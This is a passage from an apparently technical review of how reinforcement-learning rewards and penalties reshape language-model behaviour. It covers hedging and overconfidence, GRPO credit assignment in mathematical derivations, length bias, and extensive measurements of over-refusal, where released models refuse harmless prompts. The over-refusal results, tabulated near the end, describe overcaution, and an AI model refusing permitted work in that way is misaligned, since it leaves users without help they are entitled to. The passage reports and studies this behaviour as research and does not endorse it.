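| 1 if correct, 0 if not | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

In the middle row, 0.37 is exactly the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA, and 0.46 is the share on the other sets. A model that claimed full confidence in every answer would get these numbers. The confidence stated by the model in this row also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This model never had to state a confidence during training, so no reward or penalty applied to one. Yet training on correctness alone seems to have removed what little doubt the original model expressed. This is the closest result in these experiments to collateral suppression, although it concerns a number the model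 gives on request, not a hedge it chooses to include.

On mathematics, training with the confidence term gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward.

### Judges and reward models that prefer confidence

Hedges can also become rarer because a judge dislikes them. Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its scores as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfidence to this method and found that the people who chose between answers were biased against uncertain wording.

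Newer reward models are also biased against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the models it tested significantly preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one, when they should prefer the reverse. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. A correction based on the direction that tracks hedging in a reward model's internal representations reduced the bias in every model tested.

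People don't always have this bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), language models acting as judges marked down uncertain wording, but human judges were almost equally accurate with and without it (87.0% and 87.3%). The human test used only 100 examples, and the human judges were given the correct answers, so they had no need to use tone as a clue. Debate judges don't have the correct answers, so the bias in preference data is probably a better guide to debate.

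This bias raises k, the amount an audited debater loses for each hedge. It could keep the debater from hedging every claim when the auditor doesn't penalize hedged errors, but it could also remove hedges that the judge needs. A comparison model trained without the penalty therefore needs the same judge.

### Hedges inside an argument

Most of these experiments measure abstention. When the whole answer is "I don't know", a score for the answer is also a score for the admission, so it is unlikely to be misattributed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models respond to the incentive, but they hardly test what happens when a single score covers a hedge and nine other steps.

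A hedge also differs from an abstention because the debater can still use the claim. A debater who writes "probably 355 megapascals" still uses the figure in its load calculation, so the auditor has to decide how much to reduce the penalty for an error marked "probably". One option is to use the Brier score. Suppose the auditor reads "probably" as 70% confidence and a flat statement as 100%, and deducts the squared error for each claim. For a claim that is 98% likely to be true, the expected deduction is about 0.10 with the hedge and 0.02 without it. For a claim that is 60% likely to be true, it is 0.25 with the hedge and 0.40 without. Hedging lowers the expected deduction only when the claim is less than 85% likely to be true, so the rule discourages both blanket hedging and false certainty. But it requires a separate judgment on each claim, which a whole-output penalty doesn't provide.

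The few observations from longer answers differ. Kang and colleagues trained a model to write plot summaries, using a reward model that had learned to give 2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. On unfamiliar titles, the model became less specific, and described one television programme simply as a series of short films featuring puppets. It left out details it might have got wrong, and did not hedge the rest. Chen, Asai and colleagues, by contrast, report that their model acknowledged uncertainty about particular facts in its longer answers. Their reward did not penalise admissions of doubt. Neither result includes the share of true claims that were hedged before and after training.

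## Experiments on long derivations: penalties in mathematical reasoning

Each step in a mathematical derivation uses the ones before it, as in the footbridge argument, whereas a factual answer is mostly a list of separate claims. Developers usually score only the final answer, so a wrong answer penalizes every step. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for the first error in a small model's failed derivations. More than 60% of these errors came after the fiftieth step. Most failed derivations therefore contain dozens of sound steps that share the penalty, though in theory its effects on those steps can cancel out over many samples.

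### Replacing the first wrong step

In intervention training (InT), the model compares its failed derivation with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for it. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the model to imitate the sound steps before the error, followed by the replacement, and afterwards train it with ordinary GRPO.

They tested the replacements on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. When the model continued from its own wrong step, 0.0713% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.0726% when it retried from just before that step and 1.56% when it continued from the replacement. This comparison is close to the substitution test for credit assignment described earlier. The wrong step hardly lowered the expected reward, because what the model would normally have written there was almost as bad. A located penalty on that step would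 have achieved very little, since the model first had to learn what to write instead.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the full procedure. For AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, it is the percentage solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Training problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
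| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 5.53 |
| GRPO | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 13.47 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 28.83 |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 33.72 for InT and 28.26 for plain GRPO, but these averages include the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages are about 34.9 and 32.0, so the gain is about 3 points instead of 5.5. Their headline gain of nearly 14% on IMO-AnswerBench is over the untrained model. The gain over plain GRPO is 2.16 points, less than one problem in a test set of 40.

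It's also unclear whether the gain came from placing blame more accurately. The GRPO stage of InT still penalizes whole derivations. At the start of training, more than 80% of the groups contained no correct derivation, so every advantage in them was zero and plain GRPO learned nothing from them. The fine-tuning made some successes possible, which would help even if misplaced blame did no harm.

One of their comparisons does concern the sound steps. The model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once after fine-tuning on both the sound beginning and the replacement, and 162 after fine-tuning on the replacement alone. They had expected this, because a model that isn't trained on the beginning may start differently and make a different error, which the replacement doesn't address. Rewarding sound steps from failed derivations therefore helped here, but this doesn't show how much harm penalizing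 them does.

### Restarting from just before the error

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) describe Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), in which the model finds its own error without a reference solution. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts and, after a failed attempt, identifies the first wrong one. It then writes four new continuations from just before that point, and GRPO compares them. The update leaves out the thoughts that the continuations share, so sound thoughts before the error get no penalty. Another four attempts start from the prompt and get whole-output scores as usual.

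The four continuations are samples that share a long beginning, which ordinary GRPO lacks according to the theory. Samanta and colleagues also analyze an idealized version in which an oracle identifies the points where a better choice exists. They prove that if one point in ten offers a better choice, restarting only from those points needs a hundredth of the samples and guarantees about five times as much improvement per update as restarting at random.

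The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten sets of questions. SRPO had the best result on seven sets with Qwen and on six with OLMo. With Qwen, SRPO scored 74.9% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several inferences, compared with 69.5% for GRPO. On CommonsenseQA it scored 80.6% compared with 66.1%, but GRPO's results there had a standard deviation of 16.7 points over three runs. On olympiad problems like those in training, SRPO scored 25.5%, GRPO 25.0%, and the untrained model 26.0%. The larger gains were therefore outside mathematics, where it is harder to tell what the model had learned from the olympiad problems.

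Samanta and colleagues also tried restarting from a random thought. This version also leaves the earlier thoughts out of the update, but it did only about as well as GRPO. Sparing the early part of a derivation doesn't seem to be enough unless the restart is near the error.

The model wasn't very good at finding its errors. In a check on programming problems, about half of its restarts came after the point where Claude Opus 4.5 located the failure. In those cases, the error was among the thoughts left out of the update, so it got no penalty. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the restart was early enough and in 16.3% when it was too late.

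Yang et al. and Samanta et al. measured accuracy and quantities such as the randomness of the model's word choices and the size of the update per token. They did not measure whether plain GRPO makes sound steps rarer, so their results are compatible with GRPO suppressing those steps, but also with it simply learning more slowly.

### Correct derivations that lose probability

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked more directly at what a penalty does to correct text. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed, starting from the original model each time. Some correct answers barely gained probability and others lost it, even though every token in them had a positive advantage. With DeepSeek-1.5B,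 correct answers lost probability on a significant share of the questions.

When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties and kept only the positive updates, the correct answers usually gained much more. The smallest gains under GRPO came on questions where a wrong answer was nearly right. One question asked how many primes below 30 are also odd and positive. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The penalties that most harmed the correct answers included those on "odd", "prime" and "intersection", words that any sound solution would probably use.

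The cause is the shared-parameter effect from the theory of whole-output penalties. Deng and colleagues score each token in a wrong answer by comparing it with every token in the correct ones. The score is high if the model represents the preceding text similarly and makes similar prediction errors at the two points. Their method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on high-scoring tokens. When they removed the penalty from those tokens entirely, the probability of the correct answers changed more favorably than under GRPO on every question. Removing it from an equal number of random tokens helped only a little. This is good evidence of misattribution within a single update.

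The effect on accuracy is much less certain. These are averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19.10 |
| GRPO | 41.14 |
| GRPO without penalties | 39.84 |
| NTHR | 41.94 |

Most of NTHR's advantage over GRPO comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more correct answer on a 30-problem test. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose from 33.88% to 36.30%, and five more correct answers on a 40-problem test account for the whole gain. Removing all the penalties lowered accuracy, so they did more good than harm overall.

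### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and left correct answers out of the update. They compared this with training only on correct answers and with ordinary GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

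| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |

Training on penalties alone scored within a point of GRPO on the first attempt and kept the original model's success rate over many attempts. It also kept the randomness of the model's word choices near its original level, whereas training only on correct answers reduced it quickly. This suggests that whole-output penalties don't seriously damage sound reasoning, because if they did, training on penalties alone should have been the worst method.

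This method's average success is not very surprising, because rewards of 0 and −1 differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The methods differ in practice because each update has a limited size and uses a limited sample. Training on correct answers keeps raising the probability of whichever derivations the model happened to write, even on problems it already solves every time, whereas training on wrong answers stops changing the model once it stops making errors.

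Zhu and colleagues also point out that a penalty hardly affects a token the model was almost certain to write, because the more likely a token is, the less the penalty lowers its score. The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the footbridge debater has a 30% chance of writing the wrong yield strength, a 50% chance of the right one and a 20% chance of another figure. After the wrong figure receives a penalty of 1 with a step of size 1, the chances are about 12%, 68% and 20%, so nearly all the lost probability goes to the right figure, which the model already preferred.

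### How both results can be true

Deng and colleagues measured the probability of particular correct texts, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured how often the model reached a correct answer by any derivation. A particular derivation can become less likely while the total probability of all correct derivations rises. The comparison model, trained without penalties, is also more likely to produce those texts because it was trained only to repeat them.

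Both papers found that penalties improve accuracy, and both analyses imply that the harm from penalties is uneven. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis by Deng and colleagues to models that use search tools. According to its theorem, wrong answers do more damage when they resemble correct ones or when the model considered them unlikely. Routine algebra that the model writes with near certainty should therefore remain likely in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but a less certain phrase in a nearly correct answer could lose probability.

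*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from nearly correct answers than from random wrong ones. Nearly correct answers may therefore be both the most useful to penalize and the most likely to harm correct derivations when penalized. This is a reason to reduce the penalty on some of their tokens instead of discarding the whole answer.

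Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone. They prevented this by adding the correct answers back at a tenth of the usual weight. The decline could come from small harms that accumulate, but they didn't test that. They also worked mainly with Qwen models that were already strong at mathematics. Penalties alone might work less well for a model whose alternatives to the penalized answers are worse.

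Penalties have little effect on near-certain tokens, but this is only partly reassuring for argument styles. After a debater writes "355 × 2 =", the next token is nearly certain. The decision to check the result by a second method, or to add a hedge, is often close to even, so a penalty shifts it much more.

### Why wrong derivations can grow longer

Derivations often get longer during training, which suggests that penalties do more than encourage a model to say less. Many people took the growing outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on examples, as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO.

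In its common form, GRPO divides each output's update by the number of tokens in that output. Suppose the footbridge debater has already written the wrong yield strength. It can conclude there, at 500 tokens in total, or add more calculations and finish at 5,000. Either way, the transcript will fail and receive an advantage of −0.75.

| Penalty on each token | 500-token transcript | 5,000-token transcript |
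| --- | --- | --- |
| With division by length | −0.0015 | −0.00015 |
| Without division | −0.75 | −0.75 |

If the debater is equally likely to conclude or continue, the two undivided penalties cancel on average, because the transcript fails either way. Division makes the penalty for concluding ten times the penalty for continuing, so training pushes the debater to continue even though the longer transcript is no better.

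Dividing by length has the opposite effect in a passing transcript. With an advantage of +0.25, each token gets +0.0005 in the short version and +0.00005 in the long one, so training favours the short version. A reward, rather than a penalty, can therefore cause a correct derivation to lose a harmless final check.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It stopped wrong answers from growing longer and maintained the model's reasoning performance. Several popular open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, contained the same division by length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, includes Dr. GRPO among its standard repairs.

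Researchers disagree about how much the division by output length matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that outputs will grow most on hard problems, where wrong answers are more common. But the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so when there are more wrong answers, each gets a smaller penalty. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges the effect of a single GRPO step to be minor. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that treats the output as a unit when it limits the size of updates. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the accuracy of training on right and on wrong answers, and the results were the same after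 correcting for the division.

This makes length a poor measure of whether penalties suppress sound reasoning. A model could leave useful checks out of its correct derivations and still write longer outputs on average, because its failed derivations had become longer.

### What a deliberate penalty on length does elsewhere

Some developers penalize length on purpose to save computing costs, which makes it possible to see how pressure on one style affects other behaviour. In a short project in early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with this kind of penalty. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

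1 − α × s(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same problem, and s is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. One that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.89.

The model's behavior also changed on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The researchers asked it to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word. The original model was right in 94 of 100 attempts and usually checked every word. After training, it was right in 84 of 100 attempts on the same text, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. In half of the failures, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. When asked to work step by step, it went back to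 checking every word, so it had kept the ability but used it less readily.

On a programming task, a more heavily penalized version often stopped before copying out the rest of the code. It had mainly been leaving out text that didn't need to change, and its performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three models trained this way gave curt refusals more often and explained refusals less often, while the overall refusal rate changed little.

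A length penalty may not remove every kind of explanation. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. When models switched to the hinted answer, the penalized ones were more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. Shorter reasoning explained at most about 41% of this increase in the most heavily penalized model, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. The trend can reverse if every mention of the hint is counted, even one the model then dismisses.

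The word "wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders a step, is closer to an argument style. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest used "wait" more often per token than the shortest. The length penalty therefore also worked against reconsidering, and "wait" became rarer per token in correct answers during training. This resembles collateral suppression among true arguments, except that reconsidering takes tokens, so the penalty was partly meant to reduce it, and some of it may have been unnecessary. On the questions with hints, the rate of "wait" was about the same with and without the penalty.

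All of these models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a comparison on 100 ordinary chat requests found no clear change in hallucination, confusion or tone. The training also penalized length directly, and only in correct answers, whereas an audit penalizes falsehoods and affects length indirectly. The experiment shows that pressure on a style in one domain can change behaviour in another, but it does not show that penalties for errors create enough pressure to do so.

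### The same accuracy with different derivations

The length-penalty experiment also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of style. The model learned to write shorter solutions, but its accuracy held up on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in the derivations.

Success over many attempts also doesn't show whether a model uses different styles of argument. Zhu and colleagues' model solved 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, but it could have done so with many kinds of derivation or with variations on one kind. The randomness of its word choices doesn't settle this either, because a model can vary its wording and still always omit the final check.

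The mathematical experiments therefore support misattribution as a mechanism but don't establish how much it changes the derivations a model writes. Researchers could measure this by comparing correct derivations of the same problems before and after training, and counting the checks, intermediate results and alternative methods in each. Yang and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues already divide derivations into steps and mark the first wrong one. They could use those marks to identify the kinds of sound step that most often precede an error, then test whether these steps become rarer in correct derivations under plain GRPO and whether they remain when the update leaves them out.

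## Refusal training: controlled experiments and tests of released models

The experiments on mathematics seldom measured the harmless habits that a penalty might remove, but research on refusals measures a side effect directly. Language models trained to decline harmful requests often begin to decline harmless requests that resemble them, which is usually called over-refusal.

### Harmless wording that sets off refusals

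Developers often teach refusal by imitation, fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The examples don't mark which words make a request harmful. If a training request reads "Can you help me make a fake testimonial video?", the model may learn to associate refusal with the fakery, with making videos, or with the words "can you help me". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal trigger" for harmless wording that the model associates with refusal.

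To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in a training set to remove only the harmful content. A request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o also wrote three paraphrases of each one, each further from the original than the last. In this example, the most distant paraphrase is just a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

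They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which seldom refuses anything. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96.4% of the most distant paraphrases. This is weak evidence about triggers, because a model fine-tuned only on refusals can fit its training data perfectly by refusing everything.

A second, more informative run added general harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, and the model still refused 71.37% of the rewritten requests. The rate fell with each step away from the original wording, to 70.56%, 64.26% and 45.38%, as one would expect if the model had learned to react to that wording. The drop could also be partly because the distant paraphrases sound more innocent. Before any of this training, Llama 2, another model tested, refused 22.2% of the rewritten requests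 but only 3.2% of the most distant paraphrases.

Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of the triggers with those of ordinary chat requests. The chat requests that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were more similar to the triggers than the ones it answered were. That fits the shared-parameter effect described earlier.

### Matched examples and what they cost

As a remedy, they paired the rewritten requests with helpful answers and used them as the harmless part of the training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward that scored the model's own answers and a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original. The first five columns of figures show the percentage of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused,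 and the last shows the percentage of harmful requests that it answered.

| Training | Chat (Koala) | Harmless look-alikes (JailbreakBench) | School maths (GSM-8K) | Database tasks (SQL-1K) | OR-Bench, hard set | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 16.83 | 85.71 |
| Imitation, general examples | 57.22 | 96 | 95.75 | 99.1 | 99.85 | 1.36 |
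| Imitation, matched examples | 21.11 | 56 | 0.99 | 5.4 | 59.21 | 7.95 |
| Reinforcement, general examples | 6.67 | 67 | 0 | 2.1 | 98.48 | 8.22 |
| Reinforcement, matched examples | 4.44 | 18 | 0 | 1.3 | 57.09 | 25.33 |

When trained by imitation with the general examples, the model refused nearly all school mathematics questions. With the matched examples, it refused about 1%, even though those examples were about filing cabinets and videos rather than arithmetic. The effect was smaller in a version of Qwen2.5, which refused 30.4% with the general examples and none with the matched ones.

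Xue and colleagues suggest that the improvement on technical questions comes from words such as "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous in some contexts but are routine in databases. That could explain the database tasks, but school mathematics problems rarely contain such words. A likelier reason is that general examples differ from harmful ones in many ways, including topic, tone and phrasing. The model can fit the data by using any of these differences to decide when to refuse, so it may refuse a mathematics problem. A harmful request and its matched counterpart differ in little except the harm, so the model has few other differences to use. The same problem arises when a hedge always occurs with a wrong figure, because the model can fit the data by avoiding either one.

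The resemblance mattered more than the number of examples. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless set from the second level of paraphrase, refusals of chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the third level they rose to 60.3%, slightly worse than the result with 22,000 general examples.

The matched examples also made the model less safe. On SORRY-Bench, harmful compliance rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, or about 30 more of the 450 requests. With reinforcement learning, it rose by 17 percentage points. Apparently, a model that learns to answer requests almost identical to harmful ones will also answer some of the harmful ones.

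The paper's table shows that after imitation training with matched examples, Llama 3 refused more than the original model on all five sets of harmless requests. On chat, for example, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 21.1%. This contradicts the paper's text, which claims that the remedy brought refusals below the original model's level.

All these rates come from searching the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". An apology in a helpful answer can therefore count as a refusal, and a useless answer without an apology counts as harmful compliance. Such errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 95.75% and 0.99%, but they make the smaller differences less certain.

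The reinforcement-learning rows are closest to an audit penalty, because the reward scores answers that the model wrote itself. With general examples, the model still answered every mathematics question and nearly all chat requests, but it refused two-thirds of the JailbreakBench look-alikes and almost all of OR-Bench's hard set. Refusal spread much less than under imitation, and mainly to requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The KL penalty or the use of the model's own answers could explain this, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

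### What a model learns from shuffled answers

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) studies a kind of refusal that is closer to debate. The model reads an analysis that makes a causal claim, along with an instruction to act on it. Some analyses have a statistical defect, such as a survey that ignores people who didn't reply, and the model should then decline to treat the claim as established. Yin calls the experiment a knock-in study, meaning that it adds one ingredient to a model and compares the result with versions that lack it or have a broken copy of it.

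The experiment has four arms:

- Qwen2.5-14B without further training is the baseline.
- R1-Distill-14B, a released model of the same size with general training in reasoning, tests whether reasoning alone is enough.
- A third model is Qwen2.5-14B after Yin trained it to imitate good answers to 1,063 prompts and then used GRPO, with another model as the judge and a penalty for rejecting valid claims.
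- The fourth went through the same procedure, except that in the imitation stage Yin shuffled the answers so that they no longer belonged to their prompts.

| Arm | Defective claims correctly rejected (%) | Valid claims wrongly rejected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 25 | 8.9 |
| General reasoning training | 10 | 28.5 |
| Correctly paired answers | 100 | 1.1 |
| Shuffled answers | 5 | 91.1 |

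With correct pairs, the answer depends on whether the claim has a defect, so the model has to recognize defects to predict it. Shuffling removes that connection. The model can then learn only how common rejection is among the training answers, and it will reject valid and defective claims alike. Kang and colleagues saw the same effect with their badly placed "I don't know" labels.

The model rejected 91.1% of valid claims but correctly rejected only 5% of defective ones, which seems odd, but the two figures come from different raters. An automatic judge produced the 91.1% and marked 56.2% of the model's answers to defective claims as correct. AI raters who didn't know which arm an answer came from accepted only 5% of those answers in two separate sessions. Many of the answers may have contained words of rejection but discussed the wrong problem. The contrast between 1.1% and 91.1% is too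 large to dismiss, but the second figure may be inflated.

The last two arms differ because of imitation, not reward. The model with correct pairs already rejected every defective claim after the imitation stage. In the GRPO stage, the shuffling did not change the expected behaviour for any prompt, so the fourth model received rewards based on the right behaviour for 60 steps, but it still rejected nearly everything. The rewards may have varied too little within groups for GRPO to correct this. A model that rejects a valid claim 91.1% of the time will reject it in all four samples of a group about 69% of the time, and four rejections with the same reward produce no update.

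The results for the correctly trained model also need caution, because its 40 rated answers came from only eight templates and 276 of the 281 valid claims were of the same kind as the training data. Yin did not document whether the test prompts also appeared in training, so memorization could have contributed. The training improved the verdicts, but almost no answer in any arm included a calculation or comparison to check the claim.

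### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Standard refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse, so small changes in wording can change the outcome. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. The model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused when asked more bluntly for the same information.

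OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. One model scores how safe the answer is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

h × s.

In an invented example, a full set of instructions for something dangerous gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details gets 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives can also earn more than a bare one.

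To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when a request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers then compared the two on up to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. The safe-completion model gave the more helpful answer in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%, and the rest were ties.

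The reward still applies to the whole output. One seriously dangerous sentence can reduce s to 0, and the rest of the answer then earns nothing. More precise targeting of the penalty at harmful sentences therefore can't explain the improvement. The new reward changed the incentives by scoring a useful safe answer above a bare refusal, much as the experiments on factual detail did by giving credit for true claims. The imitation stage also changed, from two kinds of response to three, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

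An automatic rating of helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point on malicious requests. A bare refusal gets 1 and safety advice without direct help gets 2, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that the model complied with more requests. Ratings on benign requests are a better test of side effects, and they rose slightly, even though the reward discourages detailed instructions on dangerous topics. If that pressure also made harmless answers less helpful, the effect was too small to outweigh the gains on this scale.

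*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Tests of released models show how much over-refusal users encounter. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can look unsafe. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others ask about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing (stopping) a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

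In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause is lexical overfitting, in which words such as "kill" trigger a refusal regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the training data.

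*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one into five that should be safe to answer. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The resulting set has 80,000 prompts. A smaller hard set of around 1,000 contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so refusal rates on it are much higher than in normal use.

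Some of the refusals on the hard set may be justified. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard set. They believe the true share is lower, but choosing prompts that several models refuse will tend to select the harmful ones that passed the vote.

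In a test of 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Successive versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same trade-off. Refusals of the safe requests in the hard set fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version also refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

### Over-refusal in 2026

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six released models on these sets in August 2026 and counted an answer as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

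| Harmless prompts refused by the model (%) | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models, but they still refuse many prompts in the other two sets. The trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals also looks weaker. Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 97.4%, yet Pro refused nearly three times as many OR-Bench prompts as Flash.

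The table leaves out prompts that a separate filter stopped before the model finished answering. For Claude Opus 5, the filter stopped another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Across all 7,664 prompts in the study, including harmful ones, the filter stopped 794 and the model refused 790. A tester who counted every unanswered prompt as a refusal would therefore attribute about twice as many refusals to the model's training as it actually caused.

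Counting keywords can overestimate or underestimate refusal rates. It gave a rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5 it gave 7.0%, while the judges found 11.5%, because that model refuses in a conversational way. Röttger and colleagues had already seen GPT-4 begin a helpful answer about a dead hamster with "I'm sorry", which their keyword search counted as a refusal.

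A model can also have a low average refusal rate but a high rate in one field. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts about biological research in 91.7% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.7%. Those figures come from only 12 prompts with five trials each, so they are weak evidence about refusals in biology generally.

### Why these tests do not identify the cause

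A released model's refusal rate depends on its training data, several stages of training, its system prompt and any filters around it. Removing only the system prompt from Llama 2 reduced full refusals on XSTest from 38% to 14%. To attribute the remaining refusals to safety training, a researcher would need a copy of the model without that training, which companies seldom release.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts and marked the words suspected of causing refusals. Researchers can replace a marked word and ask again to test whether the model reacts to it in that prompt, but this doesn't explain how the model came to react that way.

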